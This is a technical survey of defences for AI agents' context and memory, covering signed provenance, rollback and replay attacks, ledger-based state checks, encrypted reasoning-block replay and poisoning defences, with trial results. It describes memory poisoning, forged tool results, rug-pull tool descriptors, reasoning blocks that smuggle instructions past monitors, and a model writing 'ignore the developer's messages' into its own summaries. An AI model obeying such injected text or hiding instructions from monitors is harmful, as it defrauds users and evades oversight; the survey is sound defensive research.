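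Ouyang and Hou ran a scripted test of three attacks without a language model. Signatures alone stopped only the attack by a writer with no registered key. They failed against a false record saved under the agent's key and against a false claim that the agent had summarized. The full system stopped all three. In a small trial with a real model, GPT-5.3-Codex made the harmful tool call in five of 20 runs without protection and in none of 20 with it.

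The weak point is the estimate of influence, because an entry counts as trusted if no parent's estimate exceeds the threshold. In Ouyang and Hou's example, the estimate is 0.9 for the first summary and falls by 30% with each further one, reaching 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22, at the fifth. With a threshold of 0.3, the note then loses its connection to the email and becomes trusted. The same happens if the agent leaves the email off the list of parents. A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions based on notes with no recorded parent, but it also blocks instructions that the user saved directly.

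### Summaries, corrections and deletions

Legitimate edits change digests too. When the harness compacts the context, it can add a step to the chain with the digests of the turns it summarized and of the summary. When the user corrects an account number, the harness can add a new version with the user's approval and a link to the old one. If the user instead edits the memory file in a text editor, the correction looks like tampering until the user confirms it.

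Deletion is harder, because a checker needs the text of every step to recompute a chain like the one for Harlow. MemLineage adds a signed marker for each deletion and keeps the original log entry, which is only a digest, so the text itself could be erased. Saidi's system keeps every note and permits only the signed erasure of the whole database, which works poorly for a user who wants to remove one private detail.

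### Key custody

A valid signature proves only that somebody used the key. If the harness keeps its key in a file beside the session history, an intruder who can edit the history can probably read the key and sign the edits. A separate signing service is safer because it never reveals the key, but an intruder who controls the harness can still request signatures. The key should never be in the model's context, where an injected instruction could get the model to repeat it.

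If a signing key is stolen, the owner can revoke it, but until then the thief can make changes that pass every check. Signatures from before the theft should remain valid, so the checker needs to know when each one was made. The thief can put a false date in a signed record, which is another reason to keep dated digests somewhere else. Rajagopalan and Rao limit the damage by giving each component its own key and permissions. This helps more if the stolen key belongs to the email tool than if it belongs to the payment tool.

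Public keys also need protection, although they are not secret. An intruder who can replace the user's registered key can sign notes as the user. MemLineage therefore rejects a second key under an existing identity and handles key replacement as a separate operation. In *MutMem V2*, the checker must get the fingerprint (a digest) of the trusted master key from outside the evidence it is examining. Otherwise a forger could supply a false history with a matching key, and the check would pass.

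### The claim of 100% detection

*Protecting Context and Prompts* reports that its system detected 100% of attacks with no false positives, across six categories that it calls exhaustive. The test set has 24 attack variants, three to five per category. The people who designed the defence also chose the attacks, so they are not a random sample of all possible attacks. Even with a random sample of 24, a perfect score would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 88%, at 95% confidence.

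It is also unclear exactly which attacks they ran, because the appendix lists the variants twice and the lists differ. For example, one list of ways to disguise a request includes references to environment variables, while the other has changes of upper and lower case instead.

The claim of no false positives is harder to assess, and the detection score is hard to interpret, because the paper describes no set of harmless requests. According to the paper, full evaluation details will follow "upon acceptance".

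Cryptography accounts for only part of the result. Some attack variants fail because the software looks for suspicious phrases, and catching the five that reword a forbidden request depends on a language model that compares the request with the user's original one. The paper classes this comparison as advisory in one table and as cryptographic in another. It relies on the lack of a valid signature to expose an injected system prompt. But an injected sentence usually arrives inside a tool result, and if the model acts on it, the agent signs the resulting instruction like any other. Then only an inherited policy that forbids the action can stop it.

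Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, and the system is built on the company's platform, which is a reason to want an independent test of the result. The companion paper reports 100% detection and no false positives on 174 test cases, but the same two people wrote it, so it isn't an independent test. Their proofs about inherited policies are more convincing than either paper's score, because a reader can check them without trusting an experiment.

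### False documents from permitted tools

In the original example, the invoice was forged before it reached the user's mailbox. The agent has permission to search the email, so its request carries a valid signature. The email tool returns the forged invoice and signs it, correctly, as the text it found. The harness computes

H₁ = SHA256(H₀ ‖ σ₁ ‖ forged invoice),

and every later check succeeds.

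Saidi measured this effect with 500 false passages, five for each of 100 questions. All 500 entered the memory with valid provenance. When the agent ignored the system's warning labels, false passages were among the top five search results for 94 questions, and 40% of its answers were correct, compared with 71% without the attack. When it used the labels, no false passage reached the top five, and 65% of its answers were correct. The labels came from a classifier that looks for suspicious patterns across passages. Saidi had tuned the classifier on the same material, so the improvement may be smaller on new attacks.

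Once someone discovers the forgery, an investigator can use the records to find the step at which 9902 entered the session and, if the notes list their parents, every later note that came from it.

### Signed web pages and media

If the supplier signs a document before sending it, the agent can check what happened to it before it arrived as well as after. C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches a signed record to a media file, which can show who issued the file and how it was edited. *Protecting Context and Prompts* contrasts C2PA with its own method, saying that C2PA signs what a model produces but does not protect what the model reads. This overstates the difference, because one company's agent may retrieve an image or document that another company signed and published.

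For retrieved material, such a signature can reveal changes made before the harness computed its own digest. It can show that a product photograph or a PDF is the file its signer issued, even if the file passed through several websites. The harness has to check the signature before extracting the text, because the extracted text no longer matches the signed file. It then has to store the result with the segment.

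Much of what an agent reads, including ordinary emails and most web pages, has no C2PA record. A missing record is weak evidence of forgery, because many publishers don't sign their files and some websites remove the records when they process uploads. A valid record, like any signature, doesn't prove that the content is true. A forger could also sign the invoice with a genuine certificate for a firm with a name similar to the supplier's, so the harness would have to check that the signer is the supplier the user approved.

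## Detecting old or misplaced content

A signature stays valid after the text it covers has gone out of date. For example, restoring the Harlow note from an August backup brings back account 4417, which Harlow has since replaced with 6120, but the old note still passes the signature check. This is a rollback, which replaces the current stored state with an older, genuine version. A replay reuses a genuine item where it does not belong, such as a "yes, pay it" from a conversation about another invoice.

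When an intruder substitutes an old version of a text or moves a text to the wrong place, an honest person still wrote the words, so a filter that looks for signs of an attack will find little. To detect the change, the checker needs a record that the intruder can't reach, showing which version is the latest and where each item belongs.

### Counters and seals

The rollback problem is older than AI agents. A company that rents cloud computers may run a program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which uses the processor's hardware to isolate the program's memory from the rest of the machine and can prove to outsiders which code is running. The program must still save its data to ordinary storage that someone else controls. Authenticated encryption hides the data and reveals any change to it, but *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) points out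 that this encryption does not stop an attacker from giving the program last month's files. Preventing this requires state continuity, which means that the program always resumes from the latest version of its stored state.

The usual method relies on a monotonic counter, a number in trusted hardware that can go up but never down. When the program saves its data, it raises the counter to n, computes a digest D of all the data, and signs the two together:

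seal = Sign(H(D ‖ n)).

When the program reads the data back, it checks the signature, compares n with the hardware counter and recomputes D. Suppose the state with 4417 has seal 7 and the state with 6120 has seal 8. Restoring August's files also restores seal 7, and its signature is valid. But the hardware counter is at 8, so the program rejects the files.

The intruder fails only because the counter is out of reach. If the program kept the number 8 in a file beside the notes, the August backup would include that file with the number 7 in it, and the restored number would match the restored notes. Pinned digests and signatures have the same weakness if they are kept in the agent's own storage. According to Burke and colleagues, most recent TEEs have no built-in counter, so designers have to add a separate security chip or use a service on other machines.

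### Contextual state continuity

In the November 2026 version of ElephantAgent, Jin and colleagues apply state continuity to agents. They protect a part of the context that they call the contextual state. At step t, this is

Cₜ = (Tₜ, Mₜ),

where Tₜ contains the tool descriptors and permissions, and Mₜ contains the standing instructions, the transcript and the agent's notes. The digest of the state is hₜ = H(Cₜ).

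The definition of continuity compares the agent with an imaginary copy on a machine that nobody can tamper with. The copy starts from the same user-approved state, C₀, and receives the same requests, model outputs and tool results as the real agent, passing through states C₁, C₂ and so on. The real agent has contextual state continuity if, whenever it begins a request after finishing t earlier ones, the state it reads has the digest hₜ of the copy's state Cₜ. If the harness cannot confirm this, it must refuse to run the request.

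An edited note fails this test because the imaginary copy never contained the edit. The note from August fails because the copy has changed since August. A single comparison therefore covers direct tampering, rollbacks and rug pulls. However, a forged Harlow email passes because it arrives as a tool result, so the imaginary copy contains it too.

Jin and colleagues include a component in the contextual state only if the agent regularly uses it to make decisions, it has a stable encoding, and protecting it is worth the overhead. Log files and build outputs do not qualify because other programs constantly rewrite them, and every change would raise a false alarm.

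### The check before each request

ElephantAgent adds a Context Guard and a ledger. The Context Guard runs with the agent inside a TEE and controls what the agent reads. The ledger is an append-only list of numbered digests that several computers keep in their own TEEs. These computers must agree on each entry, so an intruder who compromises one of them cannot change the history unnoticed.

Before each request, the guard makes the following check:

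1. It collects the tool descriptors, instructions, transcript and notes, converts them to a canonical encoding and computes their digest.
2. It sends the ledger a new random number and asks for the latest entry.
3. The ledger returns the entry's number and digest, with a signature that also covers the random number.
4. The guard checks the signature, the random number, the entry's number and the digest. If any of them is wrong, the request ends before the harness contacts the model.
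5. If they all match, the guard holds the checked state in protected memory, and the agent reads only that copy.

The random number prevents an intruder on the network from replaying one of the ledger's own old answers. Without the last step, an intruder could change a file after the check and before the agent reads it. Jin and colleagues found a gap of this kind in DeepSeek Harness, the open-source agent software they modified. The software could do other work between inspecting a model request or tool call and sending it. In four tests, a change made during that interval got through every time until they added a final check at the moment of sending.

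When the agent finishes a request, the guard computes the next state and adds its digest to the ledger before writing the state to disk. If the machine crashes between the two steps, the guard compares its record of the pending change with the ledger and either completes the change or discards it. The ledger accepts only an entry with the next number in the sequence, so if an intruder starts two copies of the agent from the same saved files, only one can add the next entry. The other fails its next check.

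If the user edits a protected file directly, the guard requires the user's approval, which specifies the file's exact contents before and after. For the Harlow note, the approval would permit only a change from 4417 to 6120. At the next request, the guard temporarily restores the old text, checks the resulting state against the ledger, and commits the new text with that request. If Harlow later moves to a third account, an intruder cannot reuse the old approval, because the note no longer contains 4417.

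### The revoked reviewer

Jin and colleagues tested the rollback with a project file that specifies which service may review the organization's code. The first version approves Reviewer-A, an external vendor. The second version revokes this approval for confidential data and allows only Reviewer-B, an internal service, to see embargoed code. Both services offer a tool with the same descriptor, so the agent has to rely on the file to choose between them.

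The intruder stops the agent, restores all its saved files to their state at the time of the first version, and lets it resume. A user then asks the agent to send an embargoed change to the currently authorized reviewer. The attack succeeds if the whole change goes to Reviewer-A.

In the rug pull attack, a review service changes its descriptor after approval to add an instruction to include any internal notes with the code. The attack succeeds if the service receives a note that the agent should have kept private. The table lists the number of leaks in ten trials of each attack.

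| System | Method | Rug pull | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemLineage | Signs memory entries and tracks their ancestors | 10 | 10 |
| A-MemGuard | Checks memories for agreement | 10 | 7 |
| Tool pinning | Compares descriptors with approved digests | 0 | 10 |
| ACE | Plans from trusted input and checks information flow | 0 | 10 |
| Tool Result Parsing | Extracts only the needed data from tool results | 8 | 10 |
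| DeepSeek Harness, unprotected | None added | 5 | 10 |
| ElephantAgent | Compares the state with an outside ledger | 0 | 0 |

Tool pinning blocked every rug pull. It blocked no rollbacks because the intruder restored the pins along with the old policy, so they all matched. MemLineage failed against the rollback because every entry in the old state still had a valid signature. An append-only log like MemLineage's can expose a rollback only if someone keeps the log's latest digest out of the intruder's reach. Jin and colleagues tested a third-party version of MemLineage because the original code was not public, so the result may not fully reflect the original design.

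With no added defence, the model withheld the note in half of the rug-pull trials, probably because an instruction to share internal notes looks suspicious. It leaked the code in all ten rollback trials, where it was following an old policy that the organization had really written. A-MemGuard prevented three of the ten leaks because its language model happened to judge the old policy unsafe for the task.

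All these trials used one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and ten trials are too few to give a precise rate. A-MemGuard leaked in seven of the ten, for example, which is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%. The small sample matters less for ElephantAgent's zeros because ElephantAgent compares digests instead of relying on a model's judgement. Those zeros should hold in further trials as long as the software is correct and the intruder cannot bypass it.

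Jin and colleagues also tested ElephantAgent itself by editing memory files, setting up a false ledger, interfering with the connection to the real one, and crashing the guard in the middle of an update. All 140 attacks failed, but the researchers chose the attacks themselves. They also designed ElephantAgent to stop rollbacks, while the other five defences mainly address other threats. The comparison is therefore good evidence that those five do not protect against rollbacks, but it does not show which defence is best overall.

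### What the protection costs

ElephantAgent slowed the agent down very little in five coding tasks. The protected and unprotected versions both completed all 50 trials. The protected version took 1.03 to 1.08 times as long as the unprotected one, or 1.02 to 1.07 times as long after Jin and colleagues removed random variation in the model's response time.

The extra time was between 0.6 and 1.0 seconds per trial. Encoding, hashing and saving the state on the agent's own machine took up most of it. Communication with the ledger took only about 60 milliseconds per trial, but all the machines were in one data centre, and a more distant ledger would be slower. The local work grows with the length of the history. In a separate test, each step took 45 milliseconds with a state of 733 kilobytes and 97 milliseconds with one of 2,911 kilobytes. The longest coding task took about a minute, so an agent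 that keeps months of history could face a larger delay. Jin and colleagues suggest using a hash chain for the transcript, so that the guard would process only the new part.

A more serious drawback is that the agent stops whenever the guard can't confirm the state. An intruder who can't mislead the agent can still disable it by deleting its saved files or blocking its connection to the ledger. The ledger also stops if most of its copies fail. In the experiment, five copies ran on two machines, so losing the machine with three copies would have stopped every protected agent.

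A crash can also cause a duplicate payment. Suppose the bank sends Harlow's 1,200 pounds, but the agent's machine fails before the ledger records the request. The restored state doesn't include the payment, so the agent may make it again when the user repeats the request. The standard solution is to give each payment a unique identifier and have the bank reject a second payment with that identifier.

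The design also needs hardware with TEEs and changes deep inside the harness. The guard has about 12,000 lines of code, and Jin and colleagues had to trace every path text could take to the model or the saved session. They intend the design for agents that can take costly, irreversible actions, such as financial transactions. For a personal agent on a laptop, a simpler option would be to keep the latest digest in a separate account. This would detect a restored backup, but not an intruder who controls the checking program.

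### Recovering from an injection

ElephantAgent does not prevent prompt injection through normal inputs. Jin and colleagues tested an agent that reads a security notice about a software package before it reports on some code. An attacker who controlled the notice added a request for the agent to include its current work in its next query. The request arrived through an ordinary tool call, so every check passed, and the ledger recorded the poisoned state as authorized.

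The ledger and the saved copies of earlier states let the user recover. The guard first verifies each record, so an intruder cannot mislead the investigation with a false history. An auditor then looks for the step where the unwanted text entered, and the guard restores the last state saved before it. GPT-6 Astra, acting as the auditor, correctly identified the third of five steps as the entry point in all ten trials and raised no alarm in ten clean sessions. The recovery command took about 1.8 seconds.

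The auditor's perfect score may not carry over to other attacks, because an instruction to share current work is easy to recognize. A forged invoice with account 9902 contains no such instruction, and an auditor might need a call from Harlow to detect the forgery. Recovery cannot retrieve money or data that has already left. It discards every change after the restored step, including legitimate ones, which the user then has to make again. If the agent saves a false note in March and nobody notices until October, the user loses seven months of changes.

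The continuity check also does not cover files outside the contextual state. In another ten trials, an intruder with access to the machine rewrote one such file, a stored copy of the security notice. The check passed each time, and the false text entered later as a tool result. Recovery again succeeded in all ten trials.

### Going back on purpose

Restoring an earlier state is a rollback, so the software needs to distinguish recovery from an attack. Burke and colleagues studied this problem in systems that deploy software, where administrators often return to an earlier release after a new one fails. Older protections treated every rollback as an attack. Administrators could instead choose from a list of past versions and their seals, but if the list is in ordinary storage, an attacker can supply an old copy whose seal is still valid. The administrator may then choose a version that the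 company has since banned because of a security flaw.

The Rebound system treats an authorized return to earlier data as a new step in the history, so the counter still goes up. It checks the request against a policy, records who made it and why, and includes the record in the latest seal. That seal also covers the list of permitted versions, so a banned version stays banned. In tests with GitLab, a service for building and deploying software, Rebound added less than a second to simple jobs and less than 5% to long ones.

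ElephantAgent's recovery follows the same principle. The guard ends the old ledger with an entry that no contextual state can match, then starts a new ledger from the restored state. If an intruder later brings back the poisoned files, those files fail the check because they refer to the old ledger.

### Encrypted reasoning blocks

Replay is a different problem, and AI companies faced it in 2026 with the blocks of encrypted reasoning that their interfaces send to customers. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers or calls a tool, and it needs those steps to continue when the tool's result arrives. A stateless interface doesn't store the steps, so the harness has to keep them and send them back. The companies encrypt the reasoning so that customers cannot read or change it, partly because competitors could train their own models on it.

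Anthropic's developer guide *Extended thinking* requires the harness to return thinking blocks complete, unmodified and in their original order while a tool call is in progress. According to AWS's *Thinking encryption*, the encrypted text is in a field named "signature", which the server uses to verify that Claude produced the block. Of the seven conditions for a sound context, this check covers where the block came from and whether anyone has altered it, but not whether it is current or belongs to this session.

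In May, the cryptographer Matthew Green tested how OpenAI's and Anthropic's servers handle altered and reused reasoning blocks (*Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, 2026). Both servers returned an error whenever he changed the encrypted part of a block, but they accepted old blocks sent back unmodified, even from other sessions and other customers' accounts. OpenAI's server also accepted blocks that a different model had written, while Anthropic's was stricter about this. Green concluded that each company probably used one global key for all its customers.

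Accepting a block does not prove that the model uses its contents. In most of Green's tests, a misplaced block had no visible effect. In one test, however, GPT-5.5 reasoned about an identity number, and after Green moved the block to a session in another account, the model mentioned the number unprompted. Green could not turn this into a serious attack. OpenAI told him it could not reproduce his results, and Anthropic said it saw no security implications. He still advised both companies to stop blocks from working across sessions and accounts.

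In August, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, by Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, showed that the problem was more serious, because misplaced blocks could expose reasoning that the companies meant to hide, including private data in logs that users had published. A block could also carry an instruction into someone else's session. The model would treat the instruction as its own earlier reasoning, and neither the user nor a monitor reading the visible conversation would see it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the findings and changed their systems, and the attacks no longer work.

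### Binding a block to its place

The companies' main remedy was to bind each block to its conversation and to the model that produced it. Authenticated encryption makes this fairly simple, because it can also cover data that the block does not contain. A fully bound block might take the form

block = Encrypt(K, reasoning; account ‖ model ‖ H(earlier messages)),

where K is the company's key. The server does not need to hide the items after the semicolon, but it has to supply the same values to decrypt the block. It knows the account from the customer's login, and it can compute the digest of the earlier messages from the request.

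Suppose the agent's reasoning about the October invoice includes "the user has confirmed this account, so there is no need to ask again". An intruder moves that block into a conversation about a different supplier. The earlier messages in that conversation have a different digest, so decryption fails and the server rejects the request. Decryption also fails if the intruder moves the block later in its original conversation, for example to a point after the user has withdrawn the confirmation.

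Each item in the binding also blocks something that honest customers do:

| Item in the binding | Replay it stops | Honest use it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Account | A block from another customer | Moving a conversation between two accounts of one company |
| Model | A block from another model | Switching models during a task |
| Earlier messages | A block from another conversation or another point in this one | Compaction, which replaces the earlier messages |

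*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* warns that companies may have to redesign compaction and model switching for this reason. It also suggests lighter measures, such as cancelling individual blocks after suspicious use. These would disrupt honest customers less, but they work only if someone notices the misuse.

OpenAI's August changes did not cover compacted histories, which it can return as encrypted items, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*. The security firm Xint found that these items could still expose hidden reasoning, and OpenAI corrected the flaw on October 23. A company therefore has to bind every kind of encrypted item it returns, since each can carry text from one place to another.

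Binding cannot detect bad instructions in an item that is authentic and in the right place, such as a summary the model wrote itself. OpenAI reported in September that, during training, an unreleased model had occasionally written unauthorized instructions into its own summaries, including one to ignore the developer's messages.

### Rejecting valid blocks

A server that checks signatures too strictly can stop a legitimate agent in the middle of a task. On January 23, 2026, Anthropic's servers began rejecting genuine reasoning blocks with invalid-signature errors. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) reports that this affected customers who mixed requests between Anthropic's own interface and the versions of Claude on Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Each service worked normally on its own. Companies often use more than one so that an agent can continue if one fails, and in this case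 that precaution exposed them to the errors.

Anthropic applied a fix about two and a half hours after announcing that it had identified the problem. New requests then worked, but some old conversations still failed. A block that one service had issued during an eight-hour period could cause an error if the harness later sent it to a different service. Anthropic could not correct these blocks because they were in customers' own saved histories.

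A harness needs a plan for such errors. According to AWS's guide, the blocks are strictly necessary only during tool use, so at other times the harness can drop a rejected block and continue. If the rejection comes between a tool call and the model's next step, the harness may have to repeat the whole turn. Repeating an email search is harmless, but if the tool has just paid Harlow, the harness must first check whether the payment went through. It also should not switch off verification in response to an error, because an error caused by a replayed block may look the same as one caused by a fault at the provider.

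### Rolling back a whole conversation

Binding, like a signature, cannot reveal that the end of a conversation is missing. If an intruder with access to the session file deletes the user's message about holding the Harlow payment until Friday, along with everything after it, every remaining block still passes the server's check, because each is in its original place, after the same messages, in the same account. The server cannot detect the deletion because a stateless interface keeps no record of how far the conversation had gone.

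The provider could store the latest digest of each conversation. The digest would reveal little about the contents, but customers who choose an interface that retains nothing might still object. A shorter history can also be legitimate, since many chat programs let a user return to an earlier message and continue from there. The provider cannot tell whether the user or an intruder shortened the history, but the harness can if it records the user's choice. ElephantAgent's check would detect the deleted message before the next request, because the transcript is part of the contextual state and its digest would no longer match the ledger.

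## Checking whether the content agrees with itself

A forged invoice that arrives by email passes the checks on digests, signatures and counters, but its account number may conflict with something else the agent has read. A consistency check looks for such conflicts by comparing what the passages mean. It can catch false statements that a digest can't, but it also makes more mistakes than those checks do.

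### Finding a contradiction

The checker first extracts claims from each segment. Ordinary software can do this for fixed fields, such as the account number on a standard invoice, while prose usually needs a language model. The harness can store each claim as a record with five parts:

(subject, attribute, value, period, source).

The checker then groups claims about the same subject and attribute and compares their values. Two claims contradict each other if their values differ, their periods overlap and the attribute can have only one value at a time. Grouping the claims first saves a lot of work, because a context with 200 claims contains 19,900 possible pairs, and most of those pairs are of unrelated claims.

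Suppose the memory note about Harlow dates from March. The checker would compare these two claims:

(Harlow Supplies, payment account, 4417, since March, memory note)

(Harlow Supplies, payment account, 9902, October, invoice)

The periods overlap in October, so the claims conflict. But the matching can easily go wrong. The checker may miss the conflict if the invoice is headed "Harlow Office Supplies Ltd" and it treats that as a different firm. It may also report a conflict between two correct numbers if Harlow has separate accounts for two departments. A forger can also exploit the dates. If the invoice includes the sentence "Our bank details changed on 1 October", the first claim appears to end in September, and the contradiction looks like an ordinary update. A checker for payments should therefore treat every change of account as a conflict, whatever explanation comes with it.

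The comparison shows only that 4417 and 9902 cannot both be right for this payment. A model can guess which is more likely, but a competent forger's letter will look like one from a supplier that has really changed banks. A harness that always keeps the old number will pay a closed account after a genuine move, while always accepting the new one would let a forger collect the payment. It is safer to hold the payment and get confirmation from a source that neither the invoice nor the note could have influenced. For example, the user could phone Harlow on a number she had before the invoice arrived, rather than the one printed on the invoice, which a forger may answer.

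### Holding the action

An agent can notice conflicting information and still act on the wrong version. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol had to point six placeholder files at archived data. Its notes contained a false record that it had approved wrong targets in the past, and an instruction to use an old folder whenever it could not confirm its work. The model compared the files and correctly identified which copies were current and which were outdated, but then pointed the placeholders at the outdated ones. This happened in both Claude Code and Codex. A single selected case doesn't show how often models do this, but it is a good reason to have the harness block the action until an authorized person or rule has settled the conflict.

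Faizan's proposed risk score applies this idea to memory. If a new note contradicts a stored one, the score rises by 40 points, and the software holds the new note until the user confirms it. A change to payment or banking details adds 20 points, and a contact or web domain new to the organization adds 30. A note listing 9902 for Harlow would score at least 60, and 90 if the forger wrote from an unfamiliar domain.

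A genuine change of bank would also score at least 60, which is acceptable because it should be confirmed by phone too. A bigger weakness is that the check favours whichever note arrived first. If a forger plants 9902 before the user has ever paid Harlow, the software will hold back the correct number when it arrives later. Faizan gives no measured detection rate. His demonstration code adds 25 points for each of several suspicious word patterns and for a missing confirmation, but it doesn't check whether a new note contradicts the old ones. TechRadar objects that scoring makes poisoning harder without changing how the agent treats a false note that gets through.

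### Withdrawing what followed from a false claim

If Harlow confirms on the phone that 9902 is a forgery, the agent may already have saved the number in a note and scheduled November's payment to it. Deleting the email would not remove the note or cancel the payment.

Researchers in artificial intelligence worked on this problem long before language models. Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) and Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-Based TMS* (1986) are the classic papers. A truth maintenance system records the reasons for each belief, called its justifications, and revises the beliefs that depend on an assumption when the assumption changes. For the Harlow payment, the record might be:

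| Belief | Justification |
|---|---|
| A. The email is a genuine invoice | Assumption |
| B. The purchase order is genuine | Assumption |
| C. Harlow's account is 9902 | A |
| D. November's payment goes to 9902 | C |
| E. The October order cost 1,200 pounds | A, or B |

The system keeps a belief as long as at least one of its justifications holds. When the user withdraws A, the system also withdraws C and then D. It keeps E because the purchase order independently supports it. Justifications must eventually lead back to an assumption. Otherwise, two notes copied from the forged email could support each other after the email was gone. De Kleer's version also records which assumptions each belief depends on, so a program can reason about both account numbers while it waits for the phone call.

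This is more selective than restoring an earlier state, and it also works across several agents. *Consistency Maintenance of State of Management Data in P2P-based Autonomic Network Management* (2016) describes versions in which each agent keeps its own record of justifications and has to agree with the others only about data they share. A subagent that receives the number 9902 should therefore also receive the reason for it.

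*Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) applies related ideas to language model agents. Its system, MATRIX, records which policies and facts each decision and task relied on. When one of them changes, MATRIX marks the dependent work as out of date and reissues only those tasks. In a simulated process for approving a new vendor, a privacy policy changed after the agent had finished all six tasks, and the change affected only one of them. Over three runs, MATRIX repeated three tasks, while a comparison system with no record of dependencies repeated all 18. Both systems ended up with current work, so the benefit was less repetition. Salas notified both systems of the change, so the experiment did not test whether they could detect it.

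MATRIX needs an accurate record of dependencies, and over-tainting can affect that record too. If the harness lists every email in the context as a reason for a conclusion, withdrawing one email can undo a whole morning's work. If it lists too few, a false conclusion can remain after the email behind it is withdrawn.

Other systems maintain stored memories in similar ways. Lin and Hao describe one that removes a saved skill from search if somebody deletes the record of a run that supported it. *MemGuard* (2026) stores links between conflicting memories and retires stale memories. It outperformed the strongest earlier memory method in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by 2.4 to 7.9 percentage points on the reported measures. The tests measured success on ordinary tasks, so they show that this upkeep is useful even without an attacker, but they don't show that it prevents attacks.

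### Voting over separate passages

When an agent retrieves many documents on the same question, it can compare their answers. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called RobustRAG. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching documents and adding them to the model's prompt. Normally the model reads all the passages together, so one planted passage can override the rest. RobustRAG instead gets a separate answer from each passage, or each small group of passages, and then combines the answers, so a planted passage can corrupt only one of them.

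For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a majority vote. Let n₁ be the number of clean passages that support the leading answer, n₂ the number that support the runner-up, and k′ the number of planted passages. The attacker can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up, so the leading answer is certain to win if

n₁ − n₂ > k′.

Suppose the agent retrieves ten passages about Harlow's account, and each yields a number. In the first case, a forger controls two of the passages, and one untampered passage has a typo. In the second case, the forger controls six.

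| Planted passages | Clean votes | Planted votes | Clean lead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 for 4417, 1 for 4471 | 2 for 9902 | 6, more than 2 | 4417 wins |
| 6 | 4 for 4417 | 6 for 9902 | 4, less than 6 | 9902 wins |

The forger cannot win with two planted passages, whatever they say, but with six, the same vote makes the forger's number look widely supported. The harness has only the ten answers and can't tell which come from planted passages, so it has to assume a limit on k′. Xiang and colleagues consider a small number realistic for web search, where an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. A small number is less realistic for a shared folder where the attacker can upload files.

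Free-text answers are harder to count because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and prompts the model again with only the common ones. Another version combines the probabilities that the model assigns to the next token after reading each passage. Both limit how much one passage can contribute.

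Xiang and colleagues report certified accuracy, the share of questions RobustRAG is guaranteed to answer correctly whatever the attacker writes. With one planted passage among ten, this was 71% for Mistral-7B and 69% for Llama-2-7B on 100 multiple-choice questions. For short written answers, it ranged from 26% to 38%. Certified accuracy fell to zero once half the passages were planted. Against two known types of attack, the system did better than its guarantee for written answers suggests, and at most 15% of the attacks produced the attacker's answer. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary retrieval, rather than ten times as long, because each separate call reads only one passage. The models are old, and a newer one would probably have different percentages, but the condition for winning the vote is arithmetic and would stay the same.

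A model that reads passages separately can miss answers that depend on more than one passage. If one letter mentions that Harlow has moved to a new bank and another lists the account at that bank, the model needs both to identify Harlow's current account. Larger groups make it more likely that the model reads both letters together, but they leave fewer votes, which weakens the guarantee.

Voting also works badly when the correct information has legitimately changed. Suppose Harlow closed account 4417 in September and moved to account 6120. If the agent retrieves nine older invoices with 4417 and one new letter with 6120, the vote selects the closed account. Giving more weight to recent documents would fix this case, but attackers can forge dates, so Xiang and colleagues don't treat timestamps as reliable evidence.

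### Comparing the reasoning behind each memory

Some false memories contradict nothing. A note that advises the agent to deal with urgent-looking emails first is sensible until one of those emails is a fraud. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, therefore compare what each memory would lead the agent to do. Their system works in five steps:

1. It retrieves several memories related to the request, four in most of the experiments.
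2. For each memory separately, the agent's model explains how the memory bears on the request. The system condenses this explanation into a reasoning path, a chain of linked items.
3. A model acting as a judge reads all the paths and writes a consensus plan.
4. The judge compares each path with the consensus. The system drops any memory whose path doesn't fit and stores that path as a lesson.
5. Before the agent acts, the system compares its plan with the stored lessons and makes it reconsider if the plan resembles a past failure.

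For the Harlow payment, three notes might each lead to "compare the invoice with the stored account, then pay", while a planted note might lead to "pay the account on the invoice without checking". The system would remove the planted note because its path differs from the other three.

Wei and colleagues tested this against AgentPoison, which plants worked examples with a trigger phrase. The table gives their results for an agent that handles health records, with two models and two methods of searching the memory (DPR and REALM). Every attack succeeded when there was no defence.

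| Set-up | Completed attacks with A-MemGuard | Accuracy without attack, before | Accuracy without attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 36.2% | 83.0% | 71.3% |
| Llama 8B, DPR | 36.2% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 12.8% | 76.6% | 75.1% |
| Llama 8B, REALM | 6.4% | 48.9% | 39.2% |

The paper's abstract claims a reduction of over 95% in attack success. That matches the retrieval stage, where success fell from 100% to about 2% or less, but completed attacks fell by between 64% and 94%. The defence made less difference on a general question-answering task, where the success rate in one set-up fell only from 48.1% to 42.9%. Against MINJA, the attack that works through ordinary queries, the success rate fell from about 67% to about 26% with GPT-4o-mini.

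A-MemGuard worked better when the agent retrieved more memories. In one health-record set-up, the rate of completed attacks fell from 42.1% with two memories to 4.3% with eight. In the earlier tests of MINJA on health records, retrieving more records had helped the attacker, probably because an undefended agent treats each extra record as another example to follow, while A-MemGuard also uses it for comparison.

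Wei and colleagues attribute their results to the structure of the reasoning. When they turned harmless and malicious records into networks of linked items, the two kinds shared less than 1% of their links on average. This is weaker evidence than it looks. A link counts as shared only if exactly the same relation appears in both kinds of record, so two sets of harmless records might also share few links.

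The method assumes that most of the memory is sound, and it needs more than one record to compare. The adapted version of A-MemGuard in *MemForm* (2026) skips validation when there is only one record, so the only note about a new supplier would go unchecked. A majority can also be wrong about an unusual case. If three notes describe routine payments and a fourth correctly warns that Harlow's invoices often contain errors, the system may remove the warning because it differs from the others.

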